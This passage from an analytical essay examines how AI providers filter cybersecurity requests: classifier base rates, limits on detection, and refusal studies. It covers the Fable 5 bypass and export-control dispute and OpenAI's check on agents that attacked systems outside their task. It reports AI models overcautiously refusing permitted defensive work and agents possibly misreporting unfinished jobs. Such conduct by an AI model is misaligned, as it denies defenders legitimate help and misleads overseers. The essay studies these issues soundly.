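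Providers also have their own reasons to block too much. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it following a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic had to withdraw the model from all users until 1 July. It returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported behaviour in more than 99 per cent of cases but, as Anthropic acknowledged, also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Failing to block a harmful request can force a provider to withdraw its model for weeks, while most of the harm from blocking a legitimate request falls on the customer. A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore block too much defensive work, although the risk of losing customers to less restrictive models gives it some reason to block less.

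## Why a request does not reveal who sent it

A provider that wants to block only attackers faces two obstacles. Attackers send a tiny share of all requests, so even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Attackers and defenders also sometimes send the same material, and a filter that reads only the text cannot then tell them apart.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

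Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives a million security requests, of which 1,000 come from attackers. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 5 per cent of the rest.

| | From attackers | From everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches nine attackers' requests out of ten, yet only 1.8 per cent of the requests it flags come from attackers. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

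posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a request comes from an attacker, before the classifier examines it, are 1 to 999 here. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the classifier flags a request from an attacker than one from an innocent sender, in this case 90 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. Because the prior odds were so low, the sender of a flagged request is still very probably innocent.

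Even if the classifier caught every request from an attacker, the attackers' share of the flags would rise only to 2 per cent. For half the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to 0.09 per cent, or about one legitimate request in 1,100.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes it in software that searches a network's records for intruders. Its example is a small network that produces a million records a day, 20 of them left by intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20, about a third of its alarms would be false if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98 per cent would be false.

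By the threshold formula for blocking, even a flag this weak justifies refusing a request if answering an attacker does more than about 55 times as much harm as turning away a defender. Closing a customer's account on the same evidence is much harder to justify. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for companies that monitor their own users: acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, but the system is useless if the company ignores its signals.

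Real classifiers can have error rates close to the illustrative ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built by the AI company Reflection AI. It reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In a test on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about security, the classifier flagged 78.7 per cent of the harmful requests and 5.7 per cent of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 14. If one security request in 1,000 were harmful, about 1.4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

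Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a request reduces false alarms considerably. In the same test, Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, wrongly flagged only one of the 750 harmless requests when the researchers set its threshold high, and it still caught 57.6 per cent of the harmful ones. One mistake is too few to give a reliable error rate, but the result suggests that a provider willing to miss about four in ten harmful requests could avoid flagging most defenders whose requests resemble the harmless ones in the test.

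Reflection AI's classifier also did well on long sessions with agents, catching 93.1 per cent of the harmful passages and flagging 5.4 per cent of the harmless sessions. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary programming sessions. It therefore seems to make mistakes much more often on some kinds of work than on others.

The researchers' labelling method probably made the long sessions look easier to classify than they are. A language model labelled each passage by answering a series of questions about the rules on misuse. Techniques useful to both attackers and defenders counted as harmful only when the purpose was malicious. When the answers allowed either label, the researchers excluded the passage from scoring. We can therefore learn little from the results about passages that the labelling model could not classify, which may include many requests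 from incident responders.

### Requests that both groups send

A raw attack log submitted by an investigator contains the attacker's own commands. An attacking agent works from nearly the same text, because it reads its earlier commands and their results before choosing its next step. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of such requests from attackers and 90 per cent of those from investigators. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a flag gives the provider no information about who sent the request. If one in 1,000 of all these requests comes from an attacker, so does one in 1,000 of the flagged ones. A provider that blocks every flagged request blocks 90 per cent of the requests from investigators.

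Building a better classifier does not solve this, because there is a limit on what any classifier can do with the same evidence. Take any set of possible requests, and compare the share of attackers' requests that fall into it with the share of defenders' requests that do. The total variation distance between the two groups is the largest gap that any set produces. It is 0 if both groups send the same requests in the same proportions, and 1 if they never send the same request. The requests that a classifier flags are one such set, so

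detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

Moving the classifier's threshold only changes which requests it flags. In the illustrative example below, requests of the same kind look alike whoever sends them.

| Kind of request | Share of attackers' requests | Share of defenders' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive | 30% | 2% |
| Material from an attack, such as logs and scripts | 60% | 38% |
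| Routine security work | 10% | 60% |

The gap is largest when the filter flags everything except the routine work, catching 90 per cent of the attackers' requests and 40 per cent of the defenders'. The distance is therefore 0.5, so any filter that catches 90 per cent of attackers' requests must also stop at least 40 per cent of defenders'. Flagging only the openly offensive requests would spare nearly all the defenders but miss 70 per cent of the attackers' requests. The classifier in the earlier example, with rates of 90 and 5 per cent, is possible only if the distance is at least 0.85.

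The inequality is a standard result in statistics. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies it to monitors, which are programs that watch AI agents for failures, and notes that the limit covers everything the monitor receives. A provider can therefore do better than the limit for text alone if it obtains other evidence about the sender, such as proof of identity.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the same inequality to software that tries to identify essays written by AI. The paper focuses mainly on students whose own writing resembles a model's, but its reasoning also applies to defenders whose work resembles an attacker's. For any group of innocent people, the false-positive rate must be at least the detection rate minus the distance between what that group writes and what the filter is meant to catch. If the distance between incident responders'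 requests and attackers' requests is 0.2, a filter that catches 90 per cent of attackers' requests must flag at least 70 per cent of the incident responders' requests.

An average, such as Anthropic's 5 per cent figure for Fable 5, can hide a high false-positive rate among incident responders. If they send 1 per cent of all legitimate requests, blocking 70 per cent of those requests adds only 0.7 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate.

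Guaranteeing every group a low rate of false alarms would also let more attacks through. In one of Garland's examples, a university insists that no student face more than a 1 per cent risk of a false accusation, and the closest any student's writing comes to the AI's is a distance of 0.05. The detector can then catch at most 6 per cent of the AI-written essays. If a provider gave incident responders the same guarantee, and their requests were equally close to attackers', its filter could catch at most 6 per cent of attackers' requests.

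These distances are invented, and a provider would struggle to measure the real ones because it seldom learns which customers were attackers. The distance also changes as attackers respond to the filter. An attacker who keeps getting blocked can stick to requests that defenders also make. This shrinks the distance, but the attacker then has to do the openly offensive work some other way. Filters are therefore most useful against requests that defenders hardly ever need to make.

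### Claims about purpose

The investigator with the suspicious script could explain that it came in a phishing email and that they work for the wholesaler. The explanation's value as evidence depends on how often attackers offer one like it. Suppose 60 per cent of defenders explain themselves this way and only 10 per cent of attackers do. The explanation then cuts the odds that the sender is an attacker to a sixth of what they were.

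If the provider began to let such requests through, attackers would have good reason to copy the explanation. Once 60 per cent of them did, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the explanation would no longer help to distinguish defenders from attackers. Anyone can type it, and the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign gave Claude a similar one. Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* had already warned in 2024 that people can easily change the intent they state.

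Models nevertheless respond to such statements. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests for identical actions that differed only in their introductions. All three refused one and complied with the other. An openly malicious introduction would be good evidence of an attacker, since few defenders would write one, but an attacker can leave it out. The researchers conclude that a user's true intent "cannot be reliably deduced" from the request alone.

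A provider could also err by treating every explanation as a trick. That would be justified only if attackers explained themselves more often than defenders do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models from 2024 refused defenders more often when the defenders said they had authorisation, possibly because the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to deceive them.

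### Evidence from conduct over time

Irregular recommends that providers look beyond a single request to how long a customer has used the system, how they normally use it and how their requests develop. A new customer who immediately asks for advanced attack techniques deserves more suspicion than one with a long record of defensive research.

Weak evidence can add up quickly. Suppose each action that a customer's agent takes is 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anybody else. One action moves the odds from 1 to 999 to only 1.2 to 999. But if the actions are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and fifty of them give

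1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100.

The posterior odds are then 9,100 to 999, or about 9 to 1, so the probability that the customer is an attacker is roughly 90 per cent. It passes 50 per cent after 38 actions. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show how a provider could identify an attacker whose individual requests all look nearly harmless.

The calculation depends heavily on the fifty actions being independent, meaning that once we know whether the customer is an attacker, knowing one action does not help to predict the others. Actions in real work are seldom independent. An investigator working on one intrusion may send fifty requests about the same files, and the requests may all look suspicious for the same reason. If they amount to only five independent pieces of evidence, the combined ratio is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and the odds that the investigator is an attacker are still about 1 to 400. A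 provider that multiplied all fifty ratios would be 90 per cent sure that this investigator was an attacker.

Garland cites a result that the number of independent samples needed to tell two groups apart reliably grows with the inverse square of the distance between their behaviour. Halving the distance requires about four times as many samples, and if the groups behave identically, no number of such samples is enough.

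A long session also gives a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, 92 per cent of harmless sessions with fifty actions would contain at least one flag. Because one false flag can interrupt a legitimate session, Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds based on how many sessions the classifier flagged, rather than how many individual actions. A provider that suspended customers after a single flag would lose most of the benefit of watching them longer.

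Evidence from conduct is also weaker when an attacker divides the work among several accounts, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Combining evidence across accounts helped, though less when there was much more ordinary traffic. Collecting evidence takes time, but in the attack Sysdig recorded in November 2025, the intruder had full administrative rights after eight minutes.

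Running commands against a live system is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than many slightly suspicious requests. An intruder's agent has to run commands on somebody's computer, read the response and decide what to do next. An investigator analysing a log may ask about the same commands, but wants to know what they did and has no need to run them on a live system. Analysing a log also does less direct harm if the provider has misjudged the customer, because the analysis itself changes nothing on the victim's machines.

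Linder and colleagues suggest that a policy could take account of this difference, for example by allowing a model to give guidance or write code but not to carry out the action. Such a policy would have allowed Hugging Face's log analysis, but it would not separate all attackers from all defenders. Live action is a better sign of an intrusion than an attacker's commands in a file, yet authorised testers also attack live systems, with the owner's permission, which a provider cannot see in the commands. An attacker can also take a model's advice and carry it out with other software.

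### OpenAI's test of its own safeguards

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI tested whether its product safeguards would have recognised what its agents were doing. The agents had run without those safeguards. OpenAI found that the systems that screen customers' traffic for dangerous security work would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe.

OpenAI also tried auto-review, a Codex option in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out. It either blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record OpenAI tested. In a separate experiment, Codex's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level.

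The case is good evidence for paying attention to conduct, because the harm was visible in what the agents did. Checking who was behind the requests would have found nothing wrong, since OpenAI's own staff had set the agents their tasks for a legitimate purpose.

OpenAI's detection rate cannot show how likely a flagged customer is to be an attacker, because OpenAI does not say how often the same safeguards flag legitimate defenders. ExploitGym's tasks require working exploits, so the output is relatively easy to recognise as dangerous, but an authorised tester's work would probably look much the same. Hugging Face's investigators were working with a log of the same agents' commands, so a classifier that recognised those commands during the attack might well have flagged them again in the log.

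Auto-review should be less prone to that mistake, because an agent can read a log without taking any risky action. But it is better suited to protecting users from their own agents than to stopping a criminal, since an intruder could simply agree when asked to confirm an action. OpenAI also applied the safeguards afterwards to records of agents that had never encountered them, so it is unclear whether agents blocked during the attack would have stopped or looked for another route.

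### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over the difference between reviewing code and repairing it led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had given the model code with security flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repairs revealed much of what the review would have contained. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

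Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by telephone. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for everybody.

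The government's side of the argument comes mainly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the controls on Anthropic's response to the government's concerns, and others say the company could have avoided them by engaging more seriously. The article also states that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A person close to Anthropic disputed the officials' account of its response, saying that the first call gave no details beyond a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

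Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got past a safeguard but regarded the result as minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes a narrow bypass, which unlocks a particular behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic considered this bypass narrow at most and said no tester had yet found a universal one. It argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

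Anthropic's later tests supported this view of the danger. Every model the company tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models. Anthropic classed the behaviour as a borderline case inside its safety margin.

Katie Moussouris went further in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post on the website of her company, Luta Security. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defence. According to Kahn, about 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter. Kahn also gives the counterargument that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in other people's code.

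Moussouris and her critics can both be right, because defenders and attackers might both ask a model to repair code. The important question is then how much an attacker gains from the answer, and in this case the gain appears to have been small. The public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic and from Moussouris, whom the company had asked to examine the researchers' report. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. But the Fox Business article gives no technical evidence for the claim that the workaround opened up the model's full abilities.

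The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

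Moussouris's prediction was partly right. A fix of some kind was possible, but Anthropic's new classifier, which provided it, also produced more false positives. Anthropic also still classifies repairing known flaws as benign and finding flaws as dual-use, but a defender who doesn't know what is wrong with a program needs the model to do both.

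## How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* gives the most detailed count of refusals. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems while professionals attack them. The students had permission to do this work, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

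The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. All three models are from 2024 and badly outdated, so a defender today may see very different rates. The study is still useful for showing which requests models refuse and how hard it is to count refusals.

### Counting refusals

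Each conversation in the study consisted of one request and one answer. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any one of a set of phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies, statements that the model could not help, references to its policies and warnings about misuse. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a model might well use in a helpful answer about a suspicious file, so the program probably counted some useful answers as refusals, especially in malware analysis.

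Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 answers themselves. Their majority verdict matched the program's for 80 per cent of the answers, but the program had labelled half of the answers as refusals, while they labelled only 35 per cent that way. The researchers conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That may be wrong, because the sample contained a far larger share of flagged answers than the full dataset. The figures imply that 35 per cent of the flagged answers were not refusals, and that 5 per cent of the unflagged ones were. At those rates, the program would have wrongly flagged about 102 of the 291 answers it flagged, but it would also have missed about 105 refusals among the other 2,099. The total number of refusals could therefore be about right even though many individual labels are wrong.

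### Suspicious words and stated permission

The study's best-known finding is that the models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request if it contained at least one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They refused 30.5 per cent of these requests and 11.2 per cent of the rest.

The paper calls the neutral requests "semantically equivalent", which suggests pairs of requests that differ only in wording, but it describes no such pairs. It compares all the requests that contain a listed word with all those that don't, and the two groups may involve different tasks. A student asking about an attack technique is more likely to write "exploit" than one who wants help with a firewall, so part of the gap may come from the task. To isolate the effect of the words, the researchers would have had to send the same model each request in two wordings.

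The listed words were also rare. Based on the published rates, only about 120 requests could have contained one, and the models refused about 36 of those. Nearly nine in ten refusals therefore involved none of the words.

The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. One program, given only whether a request contained a listed word or a statement of authorisation, rated a refused request as more likely to be refused than an answered one 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Another, which used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole text), did so 83 per cent of the time. The refusals seem to have depended on how closely a request's whole subject resembled an attack. Defenders can't do much about that, for the same reasons that their requests overlap with attackers'.

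The models refused students more often when their requests mentioned authorisation (21.8 per cent) than when they did not (11.6 per cent). But the researchers' list of authorisation phrases included "our network", which a student could write without claiming permission, and "pentest", short for penetration test, in which somebody tries to break in. Students may also have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous.

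To separate the statement from the task, the researchers had a language model remove the mentions of authorisation and keep the technical content. The refusal rate for these requests fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. This is better evidence, because the task stayed the same, but the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had already refused. If the researchers sent only those again, the rate could hardly have risen, and some of the fall may be chance, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The paper reports no test in which they sent the requests again unchanged. The group was also small, so the fall amounts to around ten answers.

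The models refused half of the requests that contained both a listed word and a mention of authorisation. This is the highest rate in the study, but it is probably based on only about ten requests.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports that the models were somewhat more willing to help when students described damage that was already happening. The effect was weak, and it disappeared if the request also contained a suspicious word or mentioned authorisation.

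### Refusals by task

The researchers sorted the requests into eight kinds of task and found large differences between them.

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The 43.8 per cent rate for system hardening is surprising, because changing a computer's settings to keep intruders out is among the most defensive kinds of security work. However, the paper does not give the number of requests for each task, so the rate could represent as few as seven refusals out of 16 requests.

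The zero refusal rate for log analysis seems to conflict with what happened to Hugging Face, whose requests to analyse an attack log were blocked. The sorting method may explain much of the conflict. A program assigned each request to the first task on a list whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last. The program would have counted a student's question about a log from a "breach" as incident response, and one that mentioned malware as malware analysis. The requests left under log analysis were probably routine, such as writing a search for failed logins, so the result is poor evidence that models accept logs full of an intruder's commands.

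### Agents that test websites

An agent can examine a system before deciding whether to attack it, so its refusals need a different kind of test. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, June 2026) presents such a test, with 29 challenges in which an agent looks for security flaws in websites.

The researchers first had to decide what an agent should refuse. They propose that it should never attack government, health-care, power-grid or transport systems, and should always agree to attack practice systems. For everything else, which is most security work, the right answer depends on context.

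The challenges come in three tiers. In the easy tier, the agent works on bare practice pages. In the medium tier, the researchers insert pages with the same kinds of flaw into the agent's view of a real organisation's website. In the hard tier, the agent plans a security assessment of a real website's existing features but is not allowed to attack them.

For the easy tier, the researchers calculated a utility score:

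utility = proficiency × (1 − refusal rate)

Proficiency is the share of practice pages on which the agent exploits the flaw. To measure the refusal rate, the researchers presented the same harmless pages under a real organisation's web address. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused on 13 per cent of these pages and had a utility of 74 per cent, which implies a proficiency of about 85 per cent.

| Model | Refusals, harmless practice pages | Utility | Refusals, realistic websites |
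|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 5% or less |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 5% or less |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | 5% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 0% | 21% |

Seven of the eight agents refused the harmless pages more often than the realistic websites, the reverse of what the researchers wanted. Jones and colleagues found that refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the setting where the agent was working. An agent examined the website, recognised it as real and refused in only 18 of 800 runs in the medium tier.

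The refusals on harmless pages matter to a company that wants to test its own website before an intruder does. They are weaker evidence about incident response, because none of the challenges involved investigating an attack. The test also covers only website flaws, and newer models have replaced most of those in the table. The researchers say there is no agreement on what agents should refuse, so another team could reasonably count some of these refusals differently.

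### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the students' test on the models that defenders use in December 2026. Most of the newer figures come from AI companies, which choose the requests they test.

In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". It also reports the share of advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into a full attack, that several models completed. The Blue tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, removes the filters around the model but leaves the model's training unchanged.

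| Model | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the model's trained refusals must have stopped nearly all of these requests. Most of the requests were for offensive tasks, though, and an investigator asking about a suspicious script would not face a 98 per cent refusal rate. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for malware analysis and incident response, but the announcement includes no completion rate for either.

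A model's refusal rate can change completely depending on the requests used to test it. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused none of the harmless requests in HackerBench, the company's own set of hacking tasks, but refused every task in CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws. Defenders also reproduce flaws. In InternetUA's *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

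Security specialists told the same Ukrainian outlet that a request might get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal on another, even after the provider had verified them. If so, a test that sends each request once won't reliably show how a model responds to any particular request.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A refusal rate measured on an ordinary test account may therefore be too low for defenders flagged because of their work.

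Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, describes refusals in everyday work in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). His team asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Fable 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of OpenWorker, an open-source agent he had helped release. Both refused. One stopped early, and the other tried to switch to a weaker model. Codex had already mapped possible lines of attack before it declined to go further. The team then completed the review with two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

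Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could download it and ask for the same review. Ng's account is a single report from a campaigner for open models, and he does not give the number of attempts. It is consistent, though, with the system card for Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic admits that its classifiers still block some harmless uses.

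Anthropic's filters have since become less strict. Logan Kelly, writing for the company Waxell, reports that Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software, but not write exploits for them. Kelly also quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards than from Fable 5's. In early testing, Fable 5.2 cut cyber blocks by about another 60 per cent. If the two reductions are comparable, Fable 5.2 blocks security work about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did. Fable 5's own rate is unknown, however, so these reductions do not show how often Fable 5.2 blocks such work. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that the filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but that figure includes correct interventions, as The Hacker News (2026) points out.

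### From a refusal to harm

The refusal rate could be higher or lower in a student competition than in a real intrusion. Students may ask for things that a professional would already know how to do. One request in *Defensive Refusal Bias* was for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train students for a competition. The student may well have had permission, but few people would call this defence. In a real intrusion, investigators have to submit much more of what the attacker left behind, which could make refusals more common.

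It is also unclear how much the refusals hurt the students. Some may have reworded a request and got an answer a minute later, but the study looked at each exchange separately and would have counted only the refusal. The researchers write that they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which could have provided some evidence of harm, but they don't report the result.

*The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, which takes time a defender cannot spare during an intrusion. The time lost depends on the task. An analyst can often read a ten-line script without help, while a log of 17,000 events could take days. Refusing to analyse the log would then do more harm than refusing dozens of short scripts, although a refusal rate counts every refusal equally.

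A better measure would be how much work a defender completes with and without the restrictions, and how long it takes. The 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that paddo discusses is one such measure, but for ordinary programming. To make a similar comparison for incident response, researchers would give the same log to restricted and unrestricted versions of one model and count the stolen credentials each found.

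Refusals may do more harm when an agent is working alone. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent cannot rephrase a request as a person can, and may report a job as finished when a refusal has left part of it undone. If each request had an independent 12.2 per cent chance of refusal, an agent that made 20 requests would be refused at least once in 93 per cent of its runs. The real figure would probably be lower because refusals tend to cluster around certain subjects, but malware is one of those subjects, so this may not hold for an agent that spends its whole run analysing it.

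The researchers did not test any agents. An agent's inability to rephrase is partly a matter of design, since its software can be built to try again, pass the request to another model or alert a person. The outcome also depends on the provider's system. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), people who use GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT or Codex may get a chance to review an action that the safeguards have flagged. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. A company that runs its defensive agent this way needs to make sure somebody notices when that happens.

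### Why a low refusal rate is not enough

A model that helps everyone, including intruders, has a refusal rate of zero. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced it had "improved" its safeguards for Fable 5.1, it meant that users were less likely to trigger them. Switching the safeguards off would have had the same effect, so readers also need to know how many harmful requests get through to judge such a change.

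A high refusal rate can be just as misleading. *RefusalBench*, a test of biology questions, compares nine models that all refused at least 95 per cent of clearly dangerous requests. Their refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 3 to 91 per cent. A model at the top of that range keeps dangerous information from attackers, but also refuses nearly everybody else.

The test ranks models by a measure called Youden's J:

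J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

J is the detection rate (the share of harmful requests a model refuses) minus the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests it refuses). A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. By this definition, J cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two groups of requests. In the HackerBench results from the Grok 4.5 model card, J separates three models that refuse harmless requests at almost the same rate.

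| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1% | 25.0% | 0.74 |

SpaceXAI makes Grok and designed the test, so Grok's first place is weak evidence that it has the best safeguards. The models refused almost none of the harmless requests, which suggests that these were easier to recognise as harmless than a log full of an intruder's commands would be.

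J gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a provider that worries more about misuse than about mistaken blocks may reasonably choose a stricter model with a lower J.

J also does not measure the quality of the answers. In the test by Jones and colleagues, the open-weight model Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3 per cent of the harmless challenges, fewer than any other model. Its utility was 2 per cent, because it could hardly ever complete the challenges it did not refuse.

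## Judging the harm of a request and verifying the user

To refuse fewer defenders without helping more attackers, a provider can judge each request by its likely consequences instead of banning topics or guessing at the sender's intentions. It can also ask customers to prove who they are, which gives it evidence that the request itself does not contain. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built programmes around proof of identity, and both changed their terms several times in 2026.

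### Five properties of a request

In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed a way to weigh the harm an answer might do against its benefit. Security experts wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them on a list of properties, ignoring any purpose the user stated. When two requests got the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, the researchers revised the list. They stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples.

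| Property | What the experts estimate | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none | Full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm if the user means to attack somebody | Negligible or none | Critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Novice | Expert with ten or more years' experience |
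| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders send similar requests | Extremely rare | Extremely common |

The researchers use four requests about the same piece of code to show how requests differ in their contribution to an attack. Checking the code for ordinary errors contributes nothing. Looking for security flaws contributes a little, since an attacker would still have to exploit them. Writing a program that exploits the flaws does the main technical work, and finding targets and running the program against them completes most of the attack.

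Offensive risk depends on how severe the harm could be, how far it could spread, whether it is reversible and how likely the victim is to notice in time. Technical complexity also matters, because refusing a simple request does little to stop an attacker who could find the answer with a web search. But complex answers are also more useful to defenders, since a small company may have no one with the necessary expertise.

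Linder and colleagues estimate harm for a single answer, because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage. They estimate benefit across all users, because many people doing ordinary work each gain a little. Roughly,

offensive utility ≈ increase in the chance that an attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds

defensive value ≈ benefit of an answer × how often defenders need it

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer improves an attacker's chances. In the formula for setting a classifier's threshold, these estimates help a provider choose H, the harm from answering an attacker, and C, the cost of blocking a defender, but they barely help with p, the probability that the request is harmful. A request that defenders rarely make is slightly more suspicious, but some legitimate maintenance jobs are rare too. The researchers suggest also estimating how often attackers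 make each request, since the ratio between attackers' and defenders' frequencies may matter more than either alone.

The properties can distinguish between requests that standard lists of attack techniques treat as identical. For example, the experts rated two requests to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a network device. Many ordinary Windows programs do this, and the experts rated the Windows request as common and low-risk. They rated the network device request as uncommon and medium-risk, partly because security tools are less likely to notice the change.

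### Explaining a script and securing a server

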